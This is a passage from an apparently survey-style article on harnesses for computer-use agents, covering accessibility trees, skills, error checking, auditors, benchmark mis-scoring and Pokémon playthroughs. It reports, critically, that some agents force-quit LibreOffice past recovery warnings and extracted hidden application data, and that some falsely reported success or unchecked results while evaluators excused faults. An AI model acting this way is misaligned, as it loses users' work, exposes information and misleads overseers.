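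Agents also neglect useful tools. Jia and colleagues report a "tool invocation rate" of 36.3% for the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and call it low. But this rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent both succeeded and chose correctly whether to use a tool. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of the tasks, so it made the right choice in about 84% of its successes. Fan and colleagues measured tool use more directly. Their reasoning model called a tool in only 55 of 309 tasks, or about a quarter of those where a tool could have helped. Rewarding it for using tools raised the share of spreadsheet tasks in which it did so from 3% to 33%, but it completed no more tasks on new material.

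A tool can also fail without returning an error. Fan and colleagues give the example of a find-and-replace call that returns "success" after replacing nothing. When a call reports success, the next screenshot seems unnecessary, so a harness may drop it to save tokens, but if the replacement never happened, that screenshot was the only evidence of the failure. In the researchers' tests, dropping these screenshots saved nothing by itself, whereas halving the number of screenshots in the window cut the input by about a third. Both changes together lowered the reasoning model's score by 3.9 points. After the researchers retrained the model under the same conditions, it scored 37.8%, against 33.0% for the version with full history, at about half the input cost.

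The strongest result for code comes from *StateAct* (2026). This harness works mainly on the files, application data and web-page structure behind the screen, and hands visual work to a separate agent. Wang and colleagues report that, with Claude Opus 4.8, it finished 26.9% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, with a partial score of 61.6%, for about $7.80 per task, or $29 per finished task. XLANG Lab's batched run, with the same model and benchmark release, finished 20.6% at about $350 per finished task. The change of harness therefore made a large difference to the cost and a modest one to the score. StateAct also manages the context window differently and checks the saved files before finishing, so the improvement can't be attributed to code alone.

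### Accessibility trees

Some software has no useful files or commands but does describe its own controls. Applications supply an accessibility tree so that screen readers can tell blind users what is on the screen. Each entry gives a control's role (such as button or text field), its name, its current value, its state and the operations it supports. In the spreadsheet example, the entry for the button that keeps the CSV format might read:

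r14, button, "Keep CSV format", enabled, press

The agent asks the harness to press r14, and the harness finds that control in the live tree. The model doesn't have to estimate a position, so the press doesn't depend on the screenshot's size or the model's pointing accuracy. The control's entry in the tree would also show that a greyed-out button was disabled, whereas clicking the button only returns "OK". References also help with batches. If the agent had used a reference to press the bin beside claim 5, the harness would have deleted claim 5 wherever it had moved to, or rejected the call if the page had rebuilt the list.

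An accessibility tree can use more tokens than a screenshot. At roughly 20 tokens per entry, a window with 78 controls uses as many tokens as one shrunken screenshot. The expense spreadsheet has 213 rows and three columns, so listing every cell would take nearly 13,000 tokens, about as many as eight screenshots. Hybrid Computer Use therefore shows the model a condensed tree, lets it search for controls that the condensed tree omits, and returns only what changed after an action.

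Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld, three times each, and compared them with CUA Driver, an open-source tool that by default sends a screenshot along with the tree:

| Version | Score | Turns per task | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 65.6% | 28.6 | 0.94 million |
| Without screenshots and mouse | 66.1% | 32.2 | 0.91 million |
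| Without the accessibility tree | 62.8% | 33.3 | 1.05 million |
| Without its skill | 64.0% | 33.5 | 0.96 million |
| CUA Driver | 62.3% | 40.7 | 2.18 million |

The accessibility tree added about three points to the score, and every run of the complete system beat every run without the tree. The screenshots and mouse reduced the number of turns but did not raise the score, at least on these tasks.

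The evidence from OSWorld 2.0 is weaker. With Claude Opus 5, the system finished 35.2% of tasks and cost about a fifth less than the leaderboard run that the researchers chose for comparison, which finished 31.4%. But Snorkel AI lists another run of the same model at 44.3%. With GPT-6 Astra, the system finished 32.4%, compared with 31.5% for CUA Driver, a difference of one task.

Accessibility trees are unreliable when applications provide poor information for them. Content that a program draws itself, such as the picture in an image editor, may have no entries. The tree may include only the rows of a long list that are currently on screen. Two controls may share a name, and a field's value may be missing or out of date. In one recorded run, the agent typed "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP, but the tree didn't show the new text. The agent saw the word in a screenshot, then went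 back to the tree to press OK.

When a control is missing from the accessibility tree, the agent has no reference to press and has to click at a screen position. So an agent with a tree still needs to click accurately, especially in the programs where that is hardest.

Models also differ in how much they use the accessibility tree. GPT-5.4 sent 80% of its desktop calls through it, while Claude Opus 5.5 sent only 6%. Opus 5.5 still scored 2.9 points higher with Hybrid Computer Use than with CUA Driver. It worked mostly with the mouse and sent two or more actions in 58% of its calls, compared with 11% to 21% for the other three models.

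### Skills

A skill is a set of instructions for a known task, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. OpenClaw, a harness that runs on the user's own Mac, comes with 53 skills. It shows the model each skill's name and a short description, and the model opens the full instructions when one clearly fits the task. The skill for Apple's Reminders app, for example, explains how to use a command-line program that adds and edits reminders. When using the mouse instead, GPT-5.4 once needed five attempts to hit the switch that gives a reminder a time.

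In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps on 676 tasks across 25 applications, using scripts to check the final state of the machine. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of the tasks with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, 73.7% in OpenClaw, and 66.9% in Agent S3, which can run code but has no skills. GPT-5.4 gained little from either harness, completing 58.4% with only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, 60.7% in OpenClaw and 58.9% in Agent S3.

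The researchers then separated the tasks that a skill covered from those that none did:

| Model | Skill available? | Screenshots only | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 50.5% | 70.2% | 80.6% |
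| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 13.8% | 37.5% | 43.1% |

Without its skills, OpenClaw did worse than the plain agent for five of eight models, so Fu and colleagues conclude that its advantage comes mainly from them. With Opus 4.6, though, OpenClaw led the plain agent by 33.5 points with a skill and still by 29.4 without one. For that model, the table doesn't support the report in Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* that the harness "lost its edge completely" on tasks without skills. Most of the Opus 4.6 lead probably comes from the shell and scripting access that OpenClaw shares with Agent S3. OpenClaw's lead over Agent S3 did disappear without skills, but it was only about five points with them.

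The count of five models also overstates the harm. Two of them could not produce OpenClaw's tool-call format and scored zero on everything. Two others lost less than three points. GPT-5.4, which lost 12 points, is the only clear case of a capable model doing better without the harness.

The benchmark also suits the skill library unusually well, because 15 of its 25 applications have a matching skill in OpenClaw. Several are command-line programs that few Mac users have heard of, such as SongSee, which makes images from sound files. An office that uses its own software would probably have fewer ready-made skills.

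Weak models can mistake a skill for a tool. Asked to find a one-time passcode in an inbox, Qwen3-VL-8B tried to call a tool named "himalaya", the name of the email skill, and twice got the reply "Tool not found". It then recorded that no passcode existed, though it had not looked at any email. Skills can also teach an agent how to use its harness. The skill in Hybrid Computer Use explains how to call the harness's tools, and with it the share of badly formed calls fell from 17.4% to 1.4%.

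Recipes don't make an agent reliable. Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw succeeded at least once in four tries on 85.2% of tasks, but on all four tries on only 58.6%. The 676 tasks are 169 originals, each written in four versions with different wording and details, and these percentages match whole numbers out of 169. If the four tries were those four versions, the agent always succeeded on 99 tasks, sometimes on 45 and never on 25. That is more consistent than its average success rate of 73.7% suggests, since four independent tries at that rate would all succeed only about 30% of the time. But on the 45 tasks with mixed results, a user who saw the agent succeed once would reasonably leave it unsupervised, and a changed file name or a rephrased request could then make it fail.

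### Avoiding the screen or mastering it

Steelman Labs objects that agents that use scripts are avoiding the interface instead of learning to use it, and the results above give this objection some support. GPT-5.4 did as well on the original OSWorld without screenshots as with them, so you can't tell much about how well an agent sees or clicks from a score it earned there with code and accessibility trees. Wang and colleagues wanted Mac tasks that required the graphical interface, but scripts could do many of the benchmark's tasks without it, so they kept only 28.

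The argument for giving screen agents other tools is that users want the task done. *StateAct* bases its design on the idea that the final state matters most in a desktop task. Wang and colleagues argue that making models work as people do may hold them back as they improve. They cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human ways of doing things.

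Judging an agent only by the final state seems reasonable when it edits a spreadsheet row, but less so where the interface protects something. When LibreOffice got in its way, one agent on *OSWORLD 2.0* repeatedly force-quit the program and ignored its document recovery warnings. XLANG Lab found agents pulling hidden data out of applications in about 14% of the runs it reviewed. Even when the final state is right, these shortcuts can lose unsaved work or expose information the user never meant to share.

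The reply also assumes that the agent can operate the software by some means other than the screen. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) deals with software that offers only the interface its human users see, as much office and phone software does. Someone who wants an agent for a phone app or an old web portal should look for scores from screen-only tests on the same kind of device, because scores from agents with shell access won't carry over.

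## Checking whether a step worked, and repairing it when it did not

A coding agent learns of many errors from the messages that failed commands return. A computer-use agent gets the same "OK" whether its click hits or misses, so it has to notice from the next screenshot that nothing happened. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) argues that most screen agents skip this check and carry on as if every click had worked, partly because their training contained few failed actions. It cites a count of 1,265 task runs in which 72.3% of the failures were timeouts after repeated, ineffective actions.

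An agent that checks the screen after acting may still misjudge an unchanged screen, because the page could be loading or the button could be broken. *GUITester* (2026) describes agents that couldn't tell these cases apart and repeated the same action until the harness ended the run. A screenshot also may not show which window received a click. In one failure from *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), the target was visible, but a different window received the click.

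### What repair is worth

Suppose that each step of a task has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result, and that the task takes 318 steps, Opus 4.7's average on *OSWORLD 2.0* when it sent one call at a time. Without any repair, the chance of a clean run is

0.99³¹⁸ ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

If the agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of a clean run rises to

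0.999³¹⁸ ≈ 0.73, or 73%.

Other repair rates give these results:

| Share of errors repaired | Lasting errors per run, on average | Runs with no lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 4% |
| 34% | 2.1 | 12% |
| 65% | 1.1 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 73% |
| 97% | 0.1 | 91% |

The 34% and 65% rows in the table match how often two models noticed errors in a test by Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*. The researchers took failed desktop runs, located the step that caused each failure, replayed the run up to or beyond that step, and handed the desktop to the agent under test. GPT-5.1 recognised the error 34% of the time and Qwen3-VL-Plus 65% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but in the table every noticed error also counts as repaired.

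The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, that an error on one step doesn't affect the next, and that an old error is as easy to repair as a new one. Bu and colleagues' results contradict the last assumption. Qwen3-VL-Plus finished 55% of the tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 34% when it took over five steps later. GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 23% to 11%. Some errors also become visible only after several steps, when they are harder to repair.

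Errors also come in clusters, which shifts the result in the other direction. If 1% of steps still went wrong but always in bursts of ten, as when an agent keeps clicking a dead button, about 73% of runs would contain no error even without repair. The 4% figure therefore illustrates how errors add up but is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

Sometimes an agent struggles more with clicking in the right place than with noticing errors. When a separate model aimed its clicks, GPT-5.1 finished 56% of Bu and colleagues' tasks instead of 23%, although it recognised errors no more often.

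### How much correcting agents do

XLANG Lab sorted the activity of five models on *OSWORLD 2.0* into fifteen categories. Each model spent under 7% of its effort on recovering from errors and repairing work. Opus 4.7 spent about 5%, or roughly 16 of its 318 calls. Across the models, checking results took about 10% of the effort. The agents left more than 80% of the tasks unfinished, so the small share spent on repairs doesn't mean they made few mistakes.

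Agents also noticed problems without changing their plans. During an audio-mixing task, one agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, but it downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and ran out of space.

In one task in FreeCAD, a program for designing mechanical parts, the agent had to save a 3D model of a support bracket that matched an engineering drawing and a reference picture. It read the dimensions from the drawing, wrote a Python script that built the part, and inspected the result. It revised the script twice, comparing the model with the picture. Then it exported the model, confirmed that the file existed, and looked at the front view again.

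After 202 steps, the bracket received a partial score of 0.35. Its holes and overall dimensions were mostly correct, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the U-shaped slots didn't match the reference part.

This agent checked and repaired its work, but it relied on pictures, while the grader compared exact geometry. A picture can show that a cylinder is far too wide but may not show a small error. The agent could have used FreeCAD's Python console, which it already had open, to get the cylinder's diameter and compare it with the drawing. That would have caught a mistake in the script but not a misread drawing, because the CAD model would have matched the misread number.

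### An audit of 150 failed runs

Agents may fail less often than their scores suggest, because the programs that grade them also make mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) audited 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The researchers randomly sampled 57 runs from OSWorld and 93 from four sets of web and office tasks, spreading the sample across agents or types of software.

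Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, separately judged every run using its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers: all 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. For these runs, the final judgment was the one both groups gave, or a majority vote if the groups differed.

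In the audit, 23 of the 150 failure verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those runs the agent had done the task but the grading program rejected the result, and in the other seven the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery data. Another five runs were unclear. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be between 10% and 22%. If 15.3% of a benchmark's failure verdicts were wrong, a score of 80% would rise to about 83%, assuming all the passes were right, which Dong and colleagues didn't check.

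For the 122 real failures, the reviewers looked for the earliest mistake that made the run fail:

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning, including ignored instructions | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out the action | 17 | 13.9% |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5% |

In 36 of the 48 checking failures, the agent repeated an action that had no effect. In one run, it clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Only nine runs failed because the agent aimed at the wrong place or control. Reviewers in *CUADebug* also found that bad aim started few of the failures.

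The causes are less certain than the verdicts, since the two models agreed on the verdict in 92.7% of runs but only moderately on the cause. A series of repeated clicks can begin with a bad click, so whether it counts as an aiming or a checking failure depends on whether the reviewer blames the first miss or the 26 that followed.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a program could flag repeated actions on an unchanged screen with very little computation. They propose this for diagnosing finished runs, but a harness could use the same test during a run and advise the agent to try something else. It would need to allow time for slow pages to load.

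### Predicting an effect, and going back

Zhang and colleagues train the agent to check its own actions. With each action, their model writes the change it expects, for example that a dialog will close. On the next turn, before choosing another action, it judges whether the new screenshot matches that prediction. Training penalises a false report of success four times as heavily as a false report of failure. After an action that left the screen unchanged, their 7-billion-parameter model chose a correct next action 52.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for UI-TARS-7B. Both the training and this test treat a failed action as one that changes nothing, so the result doesn't cover errors such as a click that opens the wrong dialog.

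Once an agent knows that a step went wrong, it may have to undo that step. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested whether agents can return software to an earlier state. They took a successful run, let the agent drift off course partway through, and gave it a few steps to get back. Then they replayed the rest of the original actions to see whether the task still succeeded, since a matching screenshot doesn't prove that the software is in the same state.

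Agents rarely returned to an earlier state unprompted. Explicit instructions to do so, with a picture of the state to restore, raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The benefit was much smaller on complete tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8%, which is within the variation between runs. EvoCUA-32B, a specialist model that almost never managed to go back, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%, apparently because failed recoveries left it further from completing the task.

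To pass the test, an agent must restore the earlier screen, but many ordinary repairs don't require this. For example, an agent that typed a wrong amount can type the right one over it.

### LongHorizon-Harness: a separate auditor

An agent that checks its own work has to doubt a result it has just produced. Screen agents often don't. In *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), they completed a plausible series of clicks and declared success without checking the exported file or the saved state. Ma and colleagues split the work among three roles in LongHorizon-Harness. In their main tests, the same model fills all of them. Each round works like this:

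1. A manager reads the user's request and the written task state, in which every requirement, file and fact carries a label such as "completed", "pending" or "untrusted". It sets one bounded subtask, with a goal, limits and criteria for accepting the result. The manager can't see the screen or run commands.
2. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context window, through either the screen or the command line. It has up to 30 minutes and receives only the request, the task state, the subtask and any relevant audit reports. Afterwards the harness discards its history and keeps a short report.
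3. An auditor, also with a fresh context, inspects the files, windows or logs with tools for looking but not changing. It can read the executor's report to find things but has to base its verdict on what it finds itself.
4. The manager updates the task state from the audit and sets the next subtask, asks the user for help, or ends the task. The harness allows at most 25 rounds.

In one test, the agent had to find when part of a video stream had dropped out and support its answer with browser charts and recorded network traffic. A dialog in Wireshark, the program for inspecting the traffic, stopped responding. Plain Claude Code retried it for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. LongHorizon-Harness scored 0.92. It recorded the failed attempt and the missing evidence in the task state, so later executors could focus on that evidence.

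With Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model and Claude Code as the executor's software, the complete harness compares with plain Claude Code as follows:

| Benchmark | Claude Code | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that mix screen and command line | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is 20 more successes in 267 runs, which shows that agents working entirely in text can benefit too. The success rate rose most on system administration tasks, from 59% to 89%, probably because an auditor can confirm that a program is installed and running. It fell from 79% to 67% on data science tasks. Ma and colleagues explain that the hidden tests for these tasks can use thresholds the agent can't see, so the auditor may confidently approve a wrong answer.

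These results compare a whole harness with a plain one, so they don't show how much the auditor contributed apart from the fresh contexts and the written task state. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, while the manager used at most about 8%, so it is worth testing whether a lighter audit would work as well.

On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.7 finished 12 of 34 tasks with the harness, up from 7 with the baseline. This is weaker evidence, because the baseline used only the screen and the harness also had a command line. The harness failed three tasks that the baseline had finished, and scored zero on two of them.

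A stronger model needs fewer rounds. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, the harness raised Opus 4.7's average score from 0.68 to 0.81 and cut its tokens by a third. Qwen's score rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but the model used more than three times as many tokens.

### Anthropic's evaluator for coding work

Anthropic tried a similar division in a harness for building whole applications. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator tests it. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on the criteria for completing it. One stage of a program for making video games had 27 criteria. The evaluator then opens the application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

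The harness used a separate evaluator because Claude praised its own work even when it was mediocre. The evaluator was just as lenient at first. In early runs it found real faults, then explained them away and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness had to read the evaluator's logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its grades seemed reasonable, but found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

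When a single agent built the game maker, the characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls. With the complete harness the game was playable, at more than 20 times the cost. One engineer compared only two runs, so this is weak evidence of how often the evaluator would make such a difference. With the newer Opus 4.6, the harness evaluated the work once at the end instead of at every stage. The evaluator was unnecessary overhead for work the model could already do reliably, but it still caught gaps in harder projects, such as a music program whose record button captured no sound.

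Anthropic's evaluator can use the application freely because the application is still being tested. An auditor for a live expense system can't submit a second claim to see whether submission works, so LongHorizon-Harness only lets its auditor observe.

### When the auditor makes the same mistake

A separate auditor helps less when it has the same evidence as the agent. If a model misreads a price in a screenshot, another copy of that model may well misread it the same way. Giving the auditor a fresh context removes the agent's earlier reasoning but doesn't help the auditor read the screenshot more accurately.

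In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model approves failed runs when it judges them from screenshots. They compared this model with their own verifier, which chooses what to inspect and can also read files, databases and settings. Both judges and the agents they evaluated ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

| Tasks | Failed runs approved by the screenshot judge | Failed runs approved by the verifier | Runs the verifier could decide |
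|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% |

Part of the verifier's advantage comes from being allowed to give no verdict, which Sun and colleagues count as a rejection. On AndroidWorld, access to stored data let the verifier settle more cases and recognise more successes, but it still approved the same share of failures.

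The verifier rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of success. In the 318-step calculation, if an auditor caught 80% of individual errors and the agent repaired all of those, about 53% of runs would end with no errors left, compared with 73% if the auditor caught 90%.

An auditor therefore needs evidence that could contradict the agent's. For an expense claim, it could open the list of submitted claims instead of rereading the confirmation message. It could also reload a page, or reopen a saved file in a different program. For the FreeCAD bracket, it would have to read the cylinder's diameter from the drawing again, preferably from an enlarged image or with a different model, and then measure the part.

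## Pokémon as a test of model against harness

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s. The player walks a character through towns, caves and buildings, trains a team of creatures, and wins eight badges by beating eight gym leaders. The game ends with a last cave, Victory Road, followed by battles against its strongest trainers.

Playing Pokémon has taken agents up to hundreds of thousands of steps (turns), compared with a few hundred tool calls for a long desktop task. Badges and caves come in a largely fixed order, so anyone watching can tell how far an agent has got. Claude, Gemini and GPT models have all played it using harnesses that different people built, so the game is useful for studying what a harness contributes.

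Pokémon is less useful for ranking models, because a full playthrough takes an agent days or weeks and almost nobody repeats one. In *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon*, Julian Bradshaw (2025) estimated that a rigorous comparison would need at least ten playthroughs, which might take a year.

### Claude's harness in 2025

In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red. He deliberately kept the harness fairly simple. At each step it sent Claude a screenshot overlaid with coordinates and with colours marking the squares the character could walk on. It also sent text read from the game's memory, such as the character's location.

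Claude could press buttons, or pick a square on the screen and have a navigator walk the character there. The navigator reached only squares in view, so Claude still had to plan its own route through any area larger than the screen. Because its context window was limited, Claude kept notes in a knowledge base, and the harness replaced the conversation with a summary when it grew too long. A second copy of Claude, the critic, helped maintain the notes and looked for signs that the first was repeating itself without making progress.

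Claude 3.7 needed about 35,000 steps to win three badges. It spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels, in its second public run and 69 hours in its third. People who log their times online finish the whole game in about 26 hours.

In the third run, Claude had trouble at Mt. Moon partly because the roads before and after it are both called Route 4. Claude knew that Route 4 led to the next city, so it kept looking for a way there that avoided the cave. When it got deep into the cave, it sometimes let its whole team faint so that the game would return it to the last place it had healed, outside. After one such return, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025), Claude deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon because it had concluded that it was past the cave.

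### Errors of seeing and errors of memory

Deleting the notes was a clear memory error, since Claude had spent days in the cave and then deleted what it had learned. Other failures came from misreading the screen. The character has to cut down certain trees to progress, and Claude 3.7 often couldn't tell these from trees that block the way permanently, a problem that better notes would not have fixed.

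Some later failures fit neither description. Claude Opus 4.5, which took over in late 2025, spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling a gym looking for the entrance, which was behind a tree that the character could cut. Claude knew it had to cut something and even tried to cut through the gym's roof. More than 13,000 steps later, after clearing another dungeon, it came back and found the tree almost at once. Its visual ability was the same on both visits, so it probably attended to a different part of the picture the second time.

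*A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), a detailed account by a follower of the stream, describes a similar case in an office tower, where Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps looking for a key card. The card lay on the floor, and Claude had decided that items on the floor were worthless. When it noticed the card, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It eventually picked the card up for no apparent reason.

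Victory Road shows how hard it can be to tell the kinds of error apart. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches there, and Opus 4.5 could not see the switches. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was stuck at the same place for months, apparently for the same reason. But one viewer who commented on the account argues that Opus 4.6 could see that the switch tiles looked different and usually dismissed them as decoration. The viewer recalls that Claude once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files. If that is right, the agent needed more than better vision.

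### Gemini's richer harness

One way to separate the causes is to change what the harness supplies. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue, which he began streaming on 28 March 2025. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives the results. Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours and, by another count, 106,505 steps. Zhang changed the harness as problems arose during that run. He then kept the design fixed for a second run, which began on 22 May and took 406.5 hours.

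*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints Google's description of the harness. The harness read data from the game's memory and laid some of it over the screenshot. It summarised the record of actions every 100 turns, and every 25 turns another copy of Gemini looked for mistakes. Gemini also had a text map of its surroundings and two tools that were copies of Gemini with special instructions. One solved boulder puzzles, and the other found routes by working through a search procedure in its reasoning and checking the result against the map. Its routes could run to 50 actions, and in extreme cases 150, while Claude's navigator stopped at the edge of the screen.

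Zhang once removed all images from Gemini's input, and it played roughly as well without them. The model was therefore playing mainly from text, and its win is weak evidence of how well it could play from screenshots. The harness had largely removed the need to read the screen by translating it into text.

The second run took half the time, but this is weaker evidence for the harness, because that run also used a newer version of the model and the first run included Zhang's experiments. Once Gemini's context grew well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Google calls this anecdotal, but it fits the phone tests in which agents did better with summaries than with full histories.

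In April 2025, Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third of the steps, though neither agent had finished. Google employees promoted this as a success for the model. Zhang himself said it did not show that Gemini was the better player, and Bradshaw agreed, since the two models were shown different things.

### One harness for several models

An anonymous researcher ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 through one harness for *Research Notes* (2025). The researcher started from a basic version of Hershey's code and changed little between models except the format of the input.

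The main addition was a tool that let a model label spots on the map, such as the door of a building. The harness repeated each label in the text and drew it on later screenshots to get around both poor vision and poor memory. The gain was immediate but small. The models stopped forgetting where they had seen the Pokémon Center, the building where the team heals, but they used the tool only after firm instructions. A wrong label, such as an entrance marked on bare ground, could distract a model for hundreds of actions.

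Other aids had mixed results. Coloured boxes on squares the character had already visited barely changed where the models went. Telling Claude to treat a forest maze as a "depth-first search", a standard method in programming, improved its exploration, though it gave up just short of the exit. Maps the models drew for themselves were often nonsense and probably did more harm than good.

The researcher concluded that vision was the more serious problem. In the first room of the game, the models usually walked to the bed or a plant, misidentified it as the staircase, and took 50 to 70 actions to find the real one. Ordinary notes and summaries handled most of the memory problems, but the models still couldn't tell how long a puzzle had taken, so they didn't always write down the solution to a hard one.

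Remembering more could even hurt. o3 recorded the wrong position for some items in a laboratory and held on to the mistake for hundreds of actions, although the screen showed the items elsewhere. Claude was better at dropping a false assumption. The researcher was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude in the same harness. The runs cost about $30 per 2,000 steps. They were informal and covered the early part of the game, so they can't settle the ranking, but they suggest that much of Gemini's lead on the streams came from its harness.

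*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more formally on a later game, Pokémon Emerald. Agents had to pass 15 milestones, ending with the first gym, as fast as possible. They received images and a little data on the team's health and levels, but no information about items or puzzles. The game kept running while a model reasoned, so slow replies made a run take longer.

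Frontier models without a harness completed effectively 0% of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The organisers' harness added a route-finding program, separate agents for battles and puzzles, a planner, and automatic summaries. With it, Gemini 3 Flash finished in 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

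A score of zero for a bare model does not show which part of the harness mattered. Some form of memory was surely necessary, because many moments in the game look alike. Harnesses for coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) offer a more informative comparison because they manage context and tools. Agents using these harnesses with the same models still lost track over thousands of decisions and often made wrong assumptions about their progress. Karten and colleagues attribute this to weak long-term memory and plans that lacked detail.

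Their results also show how misleading a single run can be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every milestone with the organisers' harness, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. A threefold difference between runs of the same system is large enough to hide many differences between models.

In the winning entry of the accompanying competition, a language model broke the route into subgoals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks by reinforcement learning. This entry finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds, while the fastest entry that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. On a fixed route, a slow language model seems to do better at writing scripts to train a faster player than at playing the game itself.

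Models can also write more of the harness. *Agent Scaffolding and Self-Adaptive Methods for Embodied, Long-Horizon Speedrunning in Pokémon Emerald* (2026), a Princeton thesis, let Gemini 3.1 Pro build and revise its own tools, skills and helper agents during a run. These harnesses matched or beat the expert-built one through about 80% of the benchmark. A frozen harness reused in a new run saved up to 20% of the effort early on but did worse in the harder parts, where the agent needed to keep adapting it.

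### Claude finishes Red and FireRed

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 became the first Claude model to finish Pokémon Red, more than a year after the stream began. A month later Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red. The table sets these runs beside the earlier ones:

| Model | Game and result | Steps | What the harness supplied besides plain screenshots |
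|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Red, three badges | About 35,000 | Marked squares, game text, navigator, notes, critic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Blue, finished | 106,505 | Game text, text map, route and puzzle tools, summaries, critic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025–26 | Red, reached Victory Road | About 200,000 | Similar to Claude 3.7's, with fewer hints |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | Red, reached Victory Road | About 30,000 | Similar to Opus 4.5's |
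| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Red, finished | Not comparable | Zoom, saved screenshots, longer button sequences; no critic |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | FireRed, finished | Not published | No maps, navigation aids or game text |

The clearest sign that the models improved is the drop from about 200,000 steps with Opus 4.5 to 30,000 with Opus 4.6. Hershey changed the harness often, but some of his changes removed help, and none of the changes that observers describe would explain a drop of that size.

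For Opus 4.7, he added a tool that enlarges part of the screen and another that saves screenshots for later reference. Neither seems to have been decisive. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without zooming, and the saved screenshots mostly helped with small things, such as recognising a building it had passed earlier. A third change let it send longer sequences of button presses in one step, so its step count could be lower than in earlier runs even if it pressed more buttons.

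Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away an item that teaches Dig, a move that lets the player leave a cave at once. Earlier Claude models had used Dig when confused, which undid their progress on the cave's puzzles. The follower calls Opus 4.7's improvement incremental and attributes the win mainly to better vision. Gemini had finished the game about two months earlier through a harness without the text map or the route and puzzle tools, though it could still write its own route-finding scripts.

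Fable 5's run is a bigger step. According to Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model played from start to finish on raw screenshots, while earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools. Claude 3.7 had needed an overlay to make sense of the screen, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or attempts, or the cost.

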